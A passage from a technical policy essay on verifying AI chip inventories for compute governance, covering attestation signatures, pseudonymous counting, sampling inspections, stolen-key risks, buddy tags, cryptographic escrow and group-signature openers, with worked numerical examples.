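That would remove much of the need for counting, but it depends on every chip having a lock that nobody can break. Baker and colleagues expect tamper-proofing to be a major technical challenge. Regulators would still have to find the chip factories and the older clusters without locks. If an operator broke some locks, an inspector who couldn't tell chips apart would struggle to find out how many. Whoever issued the licences could also shut down another country's data centres, which Ansari expects many states to find unacceptable.

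### A thousand signatures from one chip

Suppose an inspector sends 1,000 challenges to a data centre that should have 1,000 chips, and receives 1,000 valid, unlinkable signatures. The signatures may come from 1,000 chips, or the operator may have passed every challenge to a single chip, so the inspector has learned only that the operator has access to at least one genuine chip.

If signed reports don't identify the chips that produced them, an operator can falsify a total without falsifying any report. For example, three chips might each work for 700 hours in a month and a fourth for 100, for a true total of 2,200. When an inspector requests a report from each chip, the operator can have the fourth chip answer all four requests. The inspector then receives four genuine reports of 100 hours each and adds them up to 400. If the reports identified the chips, she would see that all four came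 from the same one.

Baker and colleagues describe a kind of compute accounting that starts from the number of chips. A thousand chips running for a 30-day month provide 720,000 chip-hours, and the operator must produce certificates that account for nearly all of them. According to Scher and Thiergart, the aim is to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

If the operator moves 100 of these chips to a secret site, the remaining 900 can account for at most 648,000 chip-hours, which leaves a gap of 72,000. With unlinkable certificates, the operator can fill the gap by having the remaining chips certify the same work again. The repeats would be hard to spot because a large training job normally produces many similar certificates, one from each chip that took part. With named certificates, a chip credited with more than 720 hours in the month would stand out, and the 100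 missing chips would have no certificates.

The inspector could partly solve this problem by sending all her challenges at once and setting a deadline. If a chip needs 20 milliseconds to sign, it can answer at most 50 challenges in a second, so 10,000 answers within one second would show that the operator has at least 200 chips. That is more than the one chip she could confirm without a deadline, but far fewer than 10,000. If 1% of the chips were missing, the other 9,900 could easily produce the extra 100 signatures. And if the operator had extracted a key, it could sign on as many ordinary computers as it liked, so the inspector would learn nothing from the deadline about the number of AI chips.

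The inspector can count chips without serial numbers if each chip always gives her the same pseudonym, because she can then tell when she has already counted a chip. To notice that a particular chip is missing, she would also need a list of the pseudonyms she should see.

### Finding missing chips with a sample

An inspector with a list of chips could challenge every one remotely, because producing a signature takes little computation. Physical inspections take time and staff, so she can examine only a sample in person.

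Suppose the registry contains 10,000 chips and the operator has secretly moved 100 of them, or 1%. The inspector picks entries at random and demands to see those chips. Each pick has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance that 300 picks all do so is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

She therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If she never picks the same chip twice, her chances are very slightly better.

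More generally, if a share q of the chips is missing and she wants to find at least one with probability p, the number of checks she needs is

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

| Share of registered chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the fleet hardly affects these numbers. About 300 checks are also enough to detect a 1% loss from a fleet of a million chips, but that loss is 10,000 chips. To detect the loss of 1,000 chips from that fleet, she would need about 3,000 checks.

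Shavit uses the same reasoning to work out how many chips inspectors would need to examine to catch a forbidden training run. Here, q is the probability that a randomly chosen chip contains evidence of the run. It equals the share of chips that took part, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip saved a snapshot during the monitoring period.

Suppose a rule limits training runs to about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and an operator uses twice that many. The excess would take at least 314 NVIDIA H100 chips a year to compute, or about 0.3% of a fleet of 100,000 chips. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a 30-day period. Inspectors would then need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching the run.

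Checking chips worldwide would take a larger but still feasible organisation. Shavit assumed that the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and estimated that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 a year to catch a run of this size. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

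All of these calculations assume that the inspector chooses which chip to examine. If the chips' signatures are unlinkable and she checks remotely, the operator chooses which chip responds and will always pick one that is still there. Her chance of finding a missing chip is zero, whether she makes 300 checks or 30,000.

In person, she could instead choose by position, such as the third server in a certain rack, or count the chips in the building. Either method can work for one site on one day. But an operator with several sites could move chips overnight so that she counts them again the next day. Matching serial numbers across the two days would reveal this.

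### What one stolen key can do

Verification proposals have to account for stolen keys because operators physically possess the chips. Shavit writes that hardware-security experts generally expect that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation. Chips also have software and design flaws. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind.

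How much harm one stolen key does depends on the type of signature.

| Type of signature | What a thief with one key can do | How relying parties can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Pose as one chip | Revoke that chip's certificate |
| Pseudonymous, such as DAA with a fixed basename | Pose as one chip to each inspector | Refuse that pseudonym |
| Unlinkable, such as DAA with random bases | Pose as any number of chips | Ban the secret, but only once they know it |
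| Unlinkable, with EPID's revocation | Pose as any number of chips | Ban the key once they connect a signature to the theft |
| Shared, such as AMD's VLEK | Pose as any number of the provider's chips of that type | Distrust all of them until the provider changes the key |

An inspector can sometimes detect a copy of a named key. If a thief uses the copy while the real chip is still working, the inspector may receive answers under the same chip's name from two places, or two different totals for the same month. The maker can then revoke that chip's certificate without affecting any other chip.

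A careful operator can avoid creating a duplicate by extracting the key from one of its own chips, keeping the key on a computer in the data centre, and sending the chip elsewhere. As long as the chip never answers a challenge, the inspector sees only one set of signatures and has no reason to suspect anything.

Even so, each named key can hide only one chip, so an operator who wants to hide 100 chips has to extract 100 keys. Ansari argues that states with specialised laboratories could break into individual chips but couldn't economically break into thousands. Ansari therefore thinks verification can work without perfectly tamper-proof chips, provided that attacks leave evidence inspectors can find later.

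That argument fails if the signatures are unlinkable, because extracting one chip's key would then be enough to hide the whole fleet, however hard it would be to extract another. An operator could spend months and a large budget extracting a single key, then use it to imitate 10,000 chips.

Physical inspections provide a second defence against stolen named keys. When the inspector asks to see a certain chip, the operator can't show her a computer holding the chip's key instead. If the operator brings the chip back for the inspection, the inspector can look for damage, which Shavit expects most hardware attacks to cause. By the same sampling calculation, if the operator has replaced 1% of its chips with computers holding their keys, 300 surprise inspections have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the replaced chips.

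A chip's identity also has to be hard to change. Shavit lists the permanence of the burned-in ID among the main requirements for trustworthy hardware. Ansari mentions physical unclonable functions, which derive an identifier from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, but says their security and feasibility need more research.

A dishonest chipmaker would be a harder problem because it could certify extra keys for chips that don't exist. An operator could then use those keys to respond in place of chips it had hidden or sold. The inspector would want a registry based on production counts at the factory, not on the chipmaker's list of certificates. Shavit's directory would work this way, with monitors on the production lines.

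### Registers of known machines

In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from processors already on the market. Anyone who did the same could produce valid signatures without the protections those signatures were supposed to guarantee.

One response is an allowlist, a list of machines whose signatures a relying party will accept. Companies that run confidential-computing services have created a shared register called Proof of Cloud, which links the hardware identifiers of known machines to their data centres. If somebody buys a server, extracts its key at home and signs with it, the signature will be valid but the server won't be on the register. Intel's ownership endorsements make a similar link with a signed statement about each machine.

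These registers need attestations that identify the machine, for example by an Intel PPID or an AMD hardware ID. A relying party can't look up an AMD processor that signs with a shared key and masks its ID, or a device that uses DAA with random bases.

An allowlist has limits even for customers. It can't stop someone who works in a listed data centre from extracting a key there. It also records where a machine was when somebody last checked, so a machine that has since moved could still pass.

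A customer uses a register to avoid unknown machines and doesn't care if some listed machines never appear. An inspector wants to know about every listed machine that fails to appear and any machine missing from the list. Operators can join a customer register voluntarily and list only the servers they rent out, but if an inspector's register worked that way, they could hide chips by leaving them off.

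A compulsory register would be more sensitive, especially if it covered government data centres. Baker and colleagues think states could accept one, because a list of who owns which chips is less valuable to a rival than details of what the chips are doing. They also address the risk that revealing where chips are could invite attack, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This precedent is useful, but the two rivals had similar arsenals and shared the locations as part of arms control. A country with few AI chips might see more risk in revealing where they all are.

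### What a chip's identity leaves unproved

A signature from a known chip doesn't show where the chip is, because the operator can forward challenges and answers over a network. Location checks like those the Chip Security Act might require would therefore combine the chip's identity with the timing of its answers. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers around the world and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

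The timing is reliable only while the key stays in the chip. If an operator extracted the key, a computer near one of the servers could answer for a chip on another continent. Scher and Thiergart think existing AI chips are probably not secure enough to stop the most capable states from extracting it. They suggest cameras and perimeter controls at data centres as a less technical alternative, but these require the operator to let monitors in.

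Identifying a chip doesn't show what it is computing either. Shavit notes that AI chips also run other demanding work, such as climate models, and that there is no straightforward way to tell from the chip whether it is training an AI model. Until there is, operators would have to exempt some of their chips from logging. Inspectors could still identify those chips and confirm that they were present, but would know little about what they were computing.

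A signed record of a chip's work can also be misleading. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could disguise forbidden model weights as harmless output, so inspectors would need to analyse what happened inside the cluster too. Shavit's scheme has a similar weakness, because inspectors must recognise when an operator has invented a training run to explain a snapshot, and the known methods for doing so aren't provably secure. Ansari still places proofs of such explanations at the research stage in 2026.

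An inspector can identify every registered chip without learning whether unregistered ones exist, because signatures from registered chips can't rule them out. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them all. New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from production onwards, since an operator could hide a data centre or spread its chips over many small sites.

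Exemptions for small owners can leave another gap. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines a proposal to require registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. New training methods let separate clusters exchange much less data, so they can work together over ordinary internet connections. In Rahman's simulation, 34 clusters below the limit, using hardware that costs about $31 million, could together perform 10²⁵ operations within two years. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers at 10²⁵ operations.

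The simulation, which extrapolates from smaller experiments, predicts that spreading out the chips would waste some of the computing. The resulting model would be about as good as one trained efficiently in a single data centre with a little under two-thirds as many operations. But none of the chips would have to appear in a registry that covered only larger clusters. Rahman proposes limits on a cluster's total memory as well as its speed, along with chip tracking, financial investigations and protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues also rely on people where signatures can't help, because anyone who buys, installs or maintains the hidden chips could report them.

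## Can a chip show inspectors one stable pseudonym and customers another?

An inspector can count chips by their pseudonyms, but the operator needs those pseudonyms to be useless to anyone else. DAA's basenames can satisfy both the inspector and the operator. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD don't make data-centre chips that work this way, but most of the cryptography needed already exists in DAA and EPID.

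### The reserved basename

Each chip has one secret, which an issuer has certified. The inspectorate reserves a basename for itself, such as "chip inspectorate, 2027 agreement", and customers get other basenames.

To declare its chips, the operator has each one sign a challenge from the inspectorate under the reserved basename. It then gives the inspectorate a list of each chip's pseudonym, signature, data centre, rack and slot. The signature proves that a genuine chip produced the pseudonym, so the operator can't add invented pseudonyms to the list. It also can't count one chip twice, because the chip would produce the same pseudonym both times.

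Later an inspector visits the data centre, chooses a slot, and sends a new challenge to the chip in it. The chip should answer with the pseudonym the operator declared for that slot. If the answer isn't on the list at all, she has found an undeclared chip.

A customer who used the same basename for years could recognise chips from earlier rentals and estimate the size of the fleet from the overlap, so the operator would do better to issue a new basename for every rental. The customer could still confirm that 200 rented chips are all different, but couldn't compare them with last year's chips.

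### Five chips and a false declaration

Suppose an operator has five chips with the secrets 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The reserved basename hashes to 4, customer A's to 9 and customer B's to 13. As in the earlier examples, the pseudonyms are remainders after division by 23.

| Slot | Secret | Pseudonym for the inspectorate | For customer A | For customer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
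| 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 16 |

(Some numbers appear in two columns by coincidence. With numbers of realistic size this wouldn't happen.)

The operator secretly moves the chip in slot 4 to another site but still wants to declare five chips. If it has the chip in slot 2 sign again, the list reads 16, 2, 8, 2, 6, and the inspectorate counts four chips. If the operator makes up a number for slot 4, it has no valid signature for that number.

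The operator's best option is to declare the true pseudonym, 9, with a signature from the chip it moved. The list then contains five different pseudonyms and five valid signatures, so only a visit can expose the lie. If the inspector picks slot 4, she may find it empty. The operator might instead pass her challenge to the chip in slot 2, but that chip would return pseudonym 2, not 9.

The inspector learns how many chips the operator has declared and where they should be, and she can recognise each one on her next visit. She doesn't learn their serial numbers or who rents them. Even if her list leaked, customer A couldn't find its own chips on it.

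Suppose that, before the move, customer A rented slots 1 to 3 and customer B later rented slots 2 to 4. A saw 12, 3 and 4, while B saw 6, 9 and 2. Comparing these numbers doesn't tell them whether they had the same three chips, six different ones, or something in between. If the chips had shown their certificates, the customers would have found two chips in common and estimated a fleet of 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5 chips, which is close to the true number.

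### Sales, failures and stolen keys

Inspectors can count chips across a whole country only if all operators use the same reserved basename. If two companies declare the same chip, it then has the same pseudonym on both lists. If each company had its own inspection basename, two companies could share a chip and each count it as their own. Two rival inspectorates could still use different basenames, and neither could match its list against the other's.

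Random spot checks work the same way with pseudonyms as with serial numbers, so about 300 checks still give a 95% chance of detecting that 1% of the chips are missing.

When an operator sells a chip, the chip's pseudonym moves from the seller's list to the buyer's. The inspectorate sees the transfer, but customers don't, because the new owner's customers use new basenames. Both companies have to report their chips as of the same date; otherwise, a chip in transit could appear on both lists or neither.

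Dead chips are harder to handle because they can't sign and their pseudonyms aren't printed on the outside. An operator could therefore report a working chip as dead, hand over another dead chip of the same model, and hide the working one.

The design could have operators reveal serial numbers only in this case. When a chip registers, its firmware would hash its serial number together with a random number and sign the hash under the reserved basename. The inspectorate couldn't work out the serial number without the random number. If the chip died, the operator would reveal both numbers, and an inspector would compare the serial number with the one on the dead chip. The method fails if operators can relabel chips convincingly.

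If attestations under one pseudonym come from two places at once, somebody has probably copied the chip's key, and the inspectorate can remove that pseudonym from its list. But it can't warn customers by publishing the pseudonym, because they know the chip by different pseudonyms.

EPID's signature list offers a way round this. The inspectorate lists the reserved basename with the bad pseudonym, and every chip then has to prove to its customers that it didn't produce that pair. The chip must do the whole calculation itself. According to Camenisch and colleagues, the TPM 2.0 command for anonymous signing returns the pseudonym for whichever basename the host supplies. If an AI chip did the same while checking the list, software on the host could learn its inspection pseudonym, whereas an EPID device reveals only disguised values.

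### Credentials with a limited number of uses

A stable pseudonym lets inspectors track a chip for as long as the basename is in use, even when the chip is sold or repaired. An operator may consider that too much tracking.

The simplest remedy is to use a new basename for each round of inspections. Duplicates are still visible within a round, but nobody can link a chip's pseudonym in March to its pseudonym in June. The inspectorate can then count chips but can't tell if particular ones have disappeared. If an operator moved 100 chips to a secret site and replaced them with 100 others, the total wouldn't change.

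K-times anonymous authentication is more flexible. A member of a group can produce up to k signatures without anyone being able to link them to the member or to each other. If the member signs once more, anyone with the records can work out who it was.

*Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a recent version. Each service publishes its name and its limit, k, and anyone can use them to compute k numbered bases. For each signature, the member makes a tag by combining its secret with a base it hasn't used. It proves in zero knowledge that the base is one of the k, without showing which. If the member runs out of bases and reuses one, the tag repeats.

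The member also answers the service's random challenge c. The answer is c times the member's public key plus a mask, which is a hidden number fixed by the member's secret and the base. Because of the mask, one answer reveals nothing about the public key, but two answers with the same base have the same mask.

For example, suppose the mask is 7, the public key is 4, and each answer is the remainder after division by 11. A challenge of 2 gives 7 + 2 × 4 = 15, so the answer is 4. A challenge of 5 gives 7 + 5 × 4 = 27, so the answer is 5. Subtracting the first answer from the second removes the mask. The answers differ by 1 and the challenges by 3, so 3 times the public key must leave a remainder of 1, which is only possible if the key is 4. The service looks up that key on the issuer's list of members and finds the culprit.

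This could help with compute accounting. In the example of the 1,000-chip data centre, the operator could hide 100 chips by having the others certify the same work twice. With a limit of 720 certificates per chip in a 30-day month, one per hour, the other 900 couldn't supply the missing certificates without being exposed. The inspector gets a reliable upper limit without learning which certificates came from the same chip. Plain DAA can't do this, because its signatures are either all linkable under one basename or unlimited in number.

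The scheme can also expose a dishonest issuer. If a member signs too often and its key isn't on the issuer's list, the tracing procedure identifies the issuer as at fault. An issuer could still secretly admit nonexistent chips without being detected, as long as nobody used their credentials to sign too often.

Song and colleagues use lattice mathematics, which they expect to withstand quantum computers. This matters for a registry that may last for decades, because a large quantum computer could calculate a chip's secret from an ordinary DAA pseudonym. Somebody who had kept old records could then match the inspectorate's list to customers' lists. Unlike earlier lattice versions, theirs can withdraw a member's access before it reaches its limit, and each service decides separately whom to admit.

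However, it seems poorly suited to a large registry. Each signature requires a proof covering a block of hidden data that contains N × log₂N numbers, where N is the number of membership tags available and the logarithm is rounded up. That is 140,000 numbers for 10,000 chips and 20 million for a million chips. Dividing the chips into small groups would help, but it would reduce anonymity just as it does with EPID.

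### What the design depends on

All these ways of counting work only if one chip can't act as two. The TPM 1.2 version of DAA let the host obtain new secrets by changing a counter, and each one would look like another chip. To prevent this, an AI chip would need a single secret derived from a value fixed at the factory.

The issuer must also admit each chip only once. In the scheme by Song and colleagues, the issuer gives no new credential to a key already on its list, but a chip could return with a different key. The issuer should therefore record the device identity key, which belongs to the hardware, and give only one anonymous credential per identity key. To catch an issuer that certifies nonexistent chips, the inspectorate would still need the factory counts Shavit proposed.

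Control over the basenames is just as important. A TPM doesn't check who is entitled to a basename. If AI chips worked the same way, any customer could enter the inspectorate's basename and get the chip's inspection pseudonym. Two customers could also agree on a basename and compare the resulting pseudonyms.

Firmware would have to prevent both. It could accept the reserved basename only in requests signed by the inspectorate and build every other basename from a rental number that the customer can't change. A corrupt inspector might still give a customer a signed request to run on a rented chip. The chip should therefore answer inspection requests only through the server's management connection, which customers can't reach.

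The last condition is that the answer comes from the chip in the rack. Otherwise, in the five-chip example, the operator could forward the inspector's challenge to the secret site, where the missing chip would correctly answer 9.

Timing is a poor defence at this scale. If the time a chip takes to sign varies by a tenth of a millisecond, that could hide a detour to a site 10 kilometres away. The inspector could instead disconnect the rack from the network before sending her challenge, or have the operator move the chip to a test machine she brought. Either would interrupt the customers' work, so she could check only a few chips on each visit.

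### Buddy tags

Arms-control researchers have also looked for ways to count things without identifying them. Inspectors can't count all of a country's mobile missiles at once, and missiles may move between visits. The conventional proposal is to tag every missile the treaty allows, so that any untagged missile is a violation.

*Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem* (Jordan, 1991) lists several objections to this. Inspectors would need direct access to the missiles, and militaries might fear that an enemy could use the tags for targeting. Inspectors could also recognise a missile from one inspection to the next, which would reveal something about how the military operates. If they saw it at a repair facility, they would learn about its reliability. A stable inspection pseudonym has the same drawback, because it lets inspectors recognise a chip across inspections.

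Jordan's employer, the US weapons laboratory Sandia, was developing a tag that doesn't touch the missile. Each country gets as many "buddy tags" as the treaty allows it missiles, and keeps them near the missiles. When inspectors announce a visit, the site must stop moving both missiles and tags. The inspectors then count both, and if there are more missiles than tags, the country has broken the rules. A motion sensor in each tag shows whether anyone brought it in from another site after the announcement. Each tag has its own identity but isn't assigned to a particular missile.

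The sensor has to detect a very gentle push while heavy vehicles drive past. Jordan recorded a truck loaded to 60,000 pounds driving over a speed bump four feet away and a locomotive passing 12 feet away at 45 miles per hour. After filtering, both signals were clearly distinguishable from an acceleration of ten millionths of gravity, which Jordan thought was too gentle for even a state to achieve.

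Sandia apparently never built a complete prototype. With Princeton University it returned to the idea in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017), this time for warheads. The new tag was supposed to report any movement of more than a metre and ignore anything under 75 centimetres, although the researchers admitted these distances were arbitrary. Its motion sensor and metal case each cost several thousand dollars.

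Glaser and Kütt then built a cheaper motion detector, described in *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals*. They tested it beside the track of Princeton's commuter train, whose two cars weigh about as much as a missile launcher. According to Princeton Engineering's *Princeton's small commuter line* (2020), the detectors cost $200 each and could pick up a slight push even as the train went by. Slides from Princeton University (2020) show that they compared real vibrations from the train with a simulated push.

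These trials tested the sensor but did not test inspections, and DeLand and colleagues still listed a live exercise and a search for ways to defeat the tag among the next steps.

Buddy tags work with chips that can't sign anything. A ban on moving servers during an inspection would also cause a data centre little disruption, because servers move far less often than mobile missiles. But AI servers look much like other servers, and inspectors would have to search every room that could hold one. DeLand and colleagues also report a recurring criticism that a country could display mock-ups and hide the real weapons elsewhere.

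Chips that can sign would make it harder to pass off mock-ups as real chips. At each inspection, the chips could sign under a basename that the inspectorate uses only once. The inspector would check that the number of different pseudonyms matched both the number of chips she saw and the number of tags. She would know that the chips were genuine and that their number was within the limit, but she couldn't recognise any of them on her next visit. She would still have to prevent the operator from forwarding her challenges to chips elsewhere.

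Neither tags nor pseudonyms reveal a secret site. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as separate from accounting for the known ones. DeLand and colleagues argue that tags on weapons make secret sites easier to find, because a country that wants extra weapons has to store and maintain them away from its declared sites, where intelligence agencies may notice them.

### Declaring a list without handing it over

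A declaration that gives every chip's rack and slot also reveals to the inspectorate where all the data centres are, so a government that fears an attack may refuse to provide it. Glaser and Philippe (2017) considered the same problem with warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*. They proposed that a country commit to a full declaration at the start without disclosing its contents.

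*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes how North Korea could commit to a complete declaration of its nuclear sites and reveal them one at a time. The United States wanted a complete declaration, which for North Korea would amount to handing over a list of targets. Under the scheme, North Korea would hash the information about each site, hash the results in pairs, and keep pairing until one hash remained. It would publish only that hash. To reveal a site, it would disclose that site's entry and the few hashes needed to connect it to the published one. The other entries would stay secret, and North Korea couldn't change any of them after publishing the hash.

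The researchers divided the map into 151,200 grid points and gave each an entry, including the empty ones, although they expected only 100 to 200 sites. If the United States suspected activity somewhere, it could name the location, and North Korea would have to open that entry. An inspection could wait if the site was on the list, but if it wasn't, inspectors would visit to check that nothing forbidden was happening there.

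An operator could commit to its list of inspection pseudonyms in the same way. For 10,000 chips, opening one entry would take 14 hashes, or 448 bytes with 256-bit hashes. The inspectorate would choose which entries the operator had to open, using a public source of random numbers if needed to keep either side from influencing the choice. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests such a source for choosing which missile silos a country should show to be empty.

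Escrow protects locations less well for chips than it might for warheads, because large data centres hold so many chips. If an operator has divided its chips evenly among 20 data centres, the chance that 60 random checks all miss a given centre is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Escrow would still delay disclosure of the locations, and the operator could stop opening entries if relations broke down.

A hidden list also hides duplicates, which were easy to see when the operator handed over the pseudonyms, so the operator would have to prove in zero knowledge that no two entries are the same. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) uses proofs of this general kind. Each warhead has a "passport" recording its location and status, and the country shares only hashes of the entries. With every update, the country proves that the change follows the treaty's rules, for example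 that nobody has moved the warhead to a forbidden place.

They expect the underlying records to be accurate because the United States and Russia already rely on their own inventory systems, and errors could lead to lost or stolen weapons. Cloud operators similarly need accurate records to run and bill for their machines.

*Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (Brown, 2023) describes the system's one demonstration. On 13 December 2022, the developers showed it to 25 people, including officials from the White House and the State, Energy and Defense departments. The developers had invented 50 warheads, half American and half Russian, and checked the warheads' passports against several dozen rules. They also prepared 50 challenges in which one country asks the other to reveal an entry and compares it with the hash and with its own intelligence. William Moon, who led the technical team, acknowledged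 that the system tracked only declared warheads. He said that people would need to try to break the system, and that this would probably begin after the demonstration.

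## Can anonymity be lifted for inspectors alone?

Inspection pseudonyms have to be planned in advance. When a chip signs for a customer, it uses the customer's basename, and the inspectorate can't later match that signature to its own list. Suppose investigators search a suspected smuggler's office and find an attestation that an AI chip signed for a customer last year. Plain DAA has no opener who could tell them which chip signed it.

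The first group signatures, which Chaum and van Heyst proposed in 1991, had an opener, a party that can identify the signer. In most schemes with an opener, every signature contains the signer's identity in encrypted form, and only the opener can decrypt it.

### Encrypting the chip's identity

When a chip joins a DAA group, it sends the issuer the value gᶠ, where f is its secret. The issuer can record which chip sent which value, so the value can identify the chip. For each signature, the chip encrypts gᶠ with the opener's public key and attaches the result. *Group Signatures with Selective Linkability* (Garms and Lehmann) notes that most group signatures combine signing and encryption in this way.

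With ElGamal encryption, a common method, the ciphertext has two parts:

first part = gʳ, second part = (gᶻ)ʳ × gᶠ

Here z is the opener's secret key, gᶻ is its public key, and r is a new random number that the chip picks each time. The factor (gᶻ)ʳ masks the chip's value. The opener computes the same mask by raising the first part to the power z, then divides the second part by that mask to recover the chip's value.

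As before, this example uses small numbers, with 2 as g, and keeps only remainders after division by 23. A chip with the secret 5 has the value 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. The opener's key is 7, so its public key is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. The chip picks r = 2. The first part of the ciphertext is 2² = 4. The mask is 13² = 169, which leaves 8, so the second part is 8 × 9 = 72, which leaves 3. The chip attaches (4, 3) to its signature.

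The opener computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, and then divides 3 by 8. In this arithmetic the answer is 9, because 9 × 8 = 72, which leaves a remainder of 3. The opener then looks up 9 in the issuer's records and finds the chip. If the chip picks r = 3 for its next signature, it attaches (8, 16), which shares no number with (4, 3) but also decrypts to 9.

A dishonest operator might attach random numbers or encrypt the value of somebody else's chip. The chip therefore has to prove in zero knowledge that both parts use the same r and that the encrypted value contains the same f that the issuer certified. Relying parties reject the signature if the proof fails, so customers enforce the rule even though they can't read the identity.

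### Splitting the opening key

Two inspectorates can divide the key so that neither can open a signature without the other. In the example, the key is 7, so one inspectorate could hold 3 and the other 4. The first computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 18 when divided by 23. The second computes 4⁴ = 256, which leaves 3. Multiplying the results gives 18 × 3 = 54, which leaves the mask, 8. Dividing 3 by 8 gives the chip's value, 9, as before. Neither inspectorate has to show the other its share.

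If the first inspectorate tried to use 18 as the mask on its own, it would get 4. The second, using 3, would get 1. Neither is the right chip. Guessing the missing share doesn't help either, because it could be any number from 0 to 10, and each would point to a different one of the 11 possible chip values. (With numbers this small, an inspectorate could find the missing share by trial, using the public key. With real ones it couldn't.)

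Nobody has to know the whole key. Each inspectorate can choose its own share and publish 2 raised to that share. The two published values here are 8 and 16. Their product is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13, the same public key as before.

A dishonest inspectorate could use its share to frame an innocent operator. If the second inspectorate answered 12 instead of 3, the combined mask would be 9 and the signature would seem to come from a chip with the value 8. Each inspectorate must therefore prove that it used the share behind its published number. A TPM uses the same kind of proof to show that its pseudonym and credential contain the same secret.

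With two shares, either inspectorate can also block every opening by refusing to answer. To avoid this, the inspectorates could give a third share to a neutral body and let any two of the three open a signature. The shares would then be points on a line. For example, 8, 9 and 10 at positions 1, 2 and 3 lie on a line that passes through 7 at position 0, and any two of the points are enough to find it.

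### Linking signatures without naming the chip

An opener reveals more than an inspector usually needs. To check whether two compute reports came from the same chip, she would have to learn which chip produced each one. Cryptographers have also designed narrower powers.

One option is a linking authority, which holds a key that lets it check only whether two signatures have the same signer. *Non-Interactive Plaintext (In-)Equality Proofs and Group Signatures with Verifiable Controllable Linkability* (Blazy, Derler and colleagues) adds proofs that the authority's answers are correct, so others don't have to trust it. But the authority has to compare signatures in pairs, which is impractical for large numbers. If 1,000 chips each sign a certificate every hour for a 30-day month, the 720,000 certificates form about 259 billion pairs.

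Garms and Lehmann replace the linking authority with a "converter" that handles a whole batch of certificates at once. It decrypts each chip's value and raises it to a secret power, which it chooses anew for every batch. Suppose a batch contains two certificates from the chip with the value 9 and one from a chip with the value 8. If the power is 3, the converter returns 16, 16 and 6 (modulo 23), so the inspector can see that the first two certificates came from the same chip. If the power is 2 in the next batch, the same chips appear as 12, 12 and 18, and she can't connect these results to the earlier ones.

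The converter does this without learning what the certificates contain or which ones match. The inspector first encrypts the batch with her own key, and the converter computes on the encrypted values and re-randomises them before sending them back.

This suits compute accounting well. The inspector could send a month's certificates to the converter and get them back grouped by chip under temporary names. She could then count the chips and check that no chip's total exceeds the 720 hours in a 30-day month. Garms and Lehmann prove that, if the issuer is honest, someone who controls several group members can't make them look like more members after conversion, so an operator with 900 chips couldn't pass them off as 1,000.

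The scheme assumes that whoever requests the conversion follows the rules and submits only data that came with valid signatures. That is reasonable for a company protecting its own users, but operators may not trust a foreign inspectorate to do so. The contents of the certificates can also undo the protection. If a certificate with unusual contents appears in two batches, the inspector can recognise it in both and connect everything grouped with it. *Selectively Linkable Group Signatures* (Fraser, Garms and Lehmann, 2021) revises the scheme for stronger security while keeping the signatures verifiable.

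### Following one chip

Sometimes an inspector instead starts with a particular chip, perhaps because someone stole it, and wants to find everything it signed. With an ordinary opener, she would have to open every signature from every chip to find the ones from that chip.

In *Traceable Signatures*, Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung describe a scheme in which the group's manager can release a secret for recognising one member's signatures and nobody else's. Several agents with this secret can search different collections of signatures at once. The test resembles checking signatures against a leaked DAA secret, except that the agents can't use the secret they receive to sign as the chip.

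The scheme also lets a signer prove that a particular signature is its own without exposing its other signatures. An operator could use this to show that a disputed certificate came from one of its chips. But anyone who keeps a copy of a chip's tracing secret can recognise its future signatures too, so an operator would want a new credential for any chip that inspectors traced and then cleared.

### Opening by message or date

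Another approach limits which messages the opener can trace to their signers. Emura, Hanaoka and colleagues (2019), in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening*, point out that ordinary group signatures give signers no privacy from the opener. They add a second authority, the "admitter", who can't identify anyone but decides which messages the opener may investigate. The admitter issues a token for each of these messages, which lets the opener identify everyone who signed that message.

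Their example is an automated car park where each driver signs the date on arrival. If someone commits a murder there, the admitter issues a token for that date. The opener can then identify who entered that day, but not who entered on any other day.

The design encrypts the signer's identity in two layers. The opener's key removes one layer. The other uses identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key and one authority can produce the matching secret key. Here the signed message is the public key, and the token is the matching secret key.

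For chips, the text could be a month and a region. It couldn't be the whole attestation, because every attestation contains a new random challenge and would need its own token. The chip would have to encrypt its identity under the month and region and prove that it had used the right ones.

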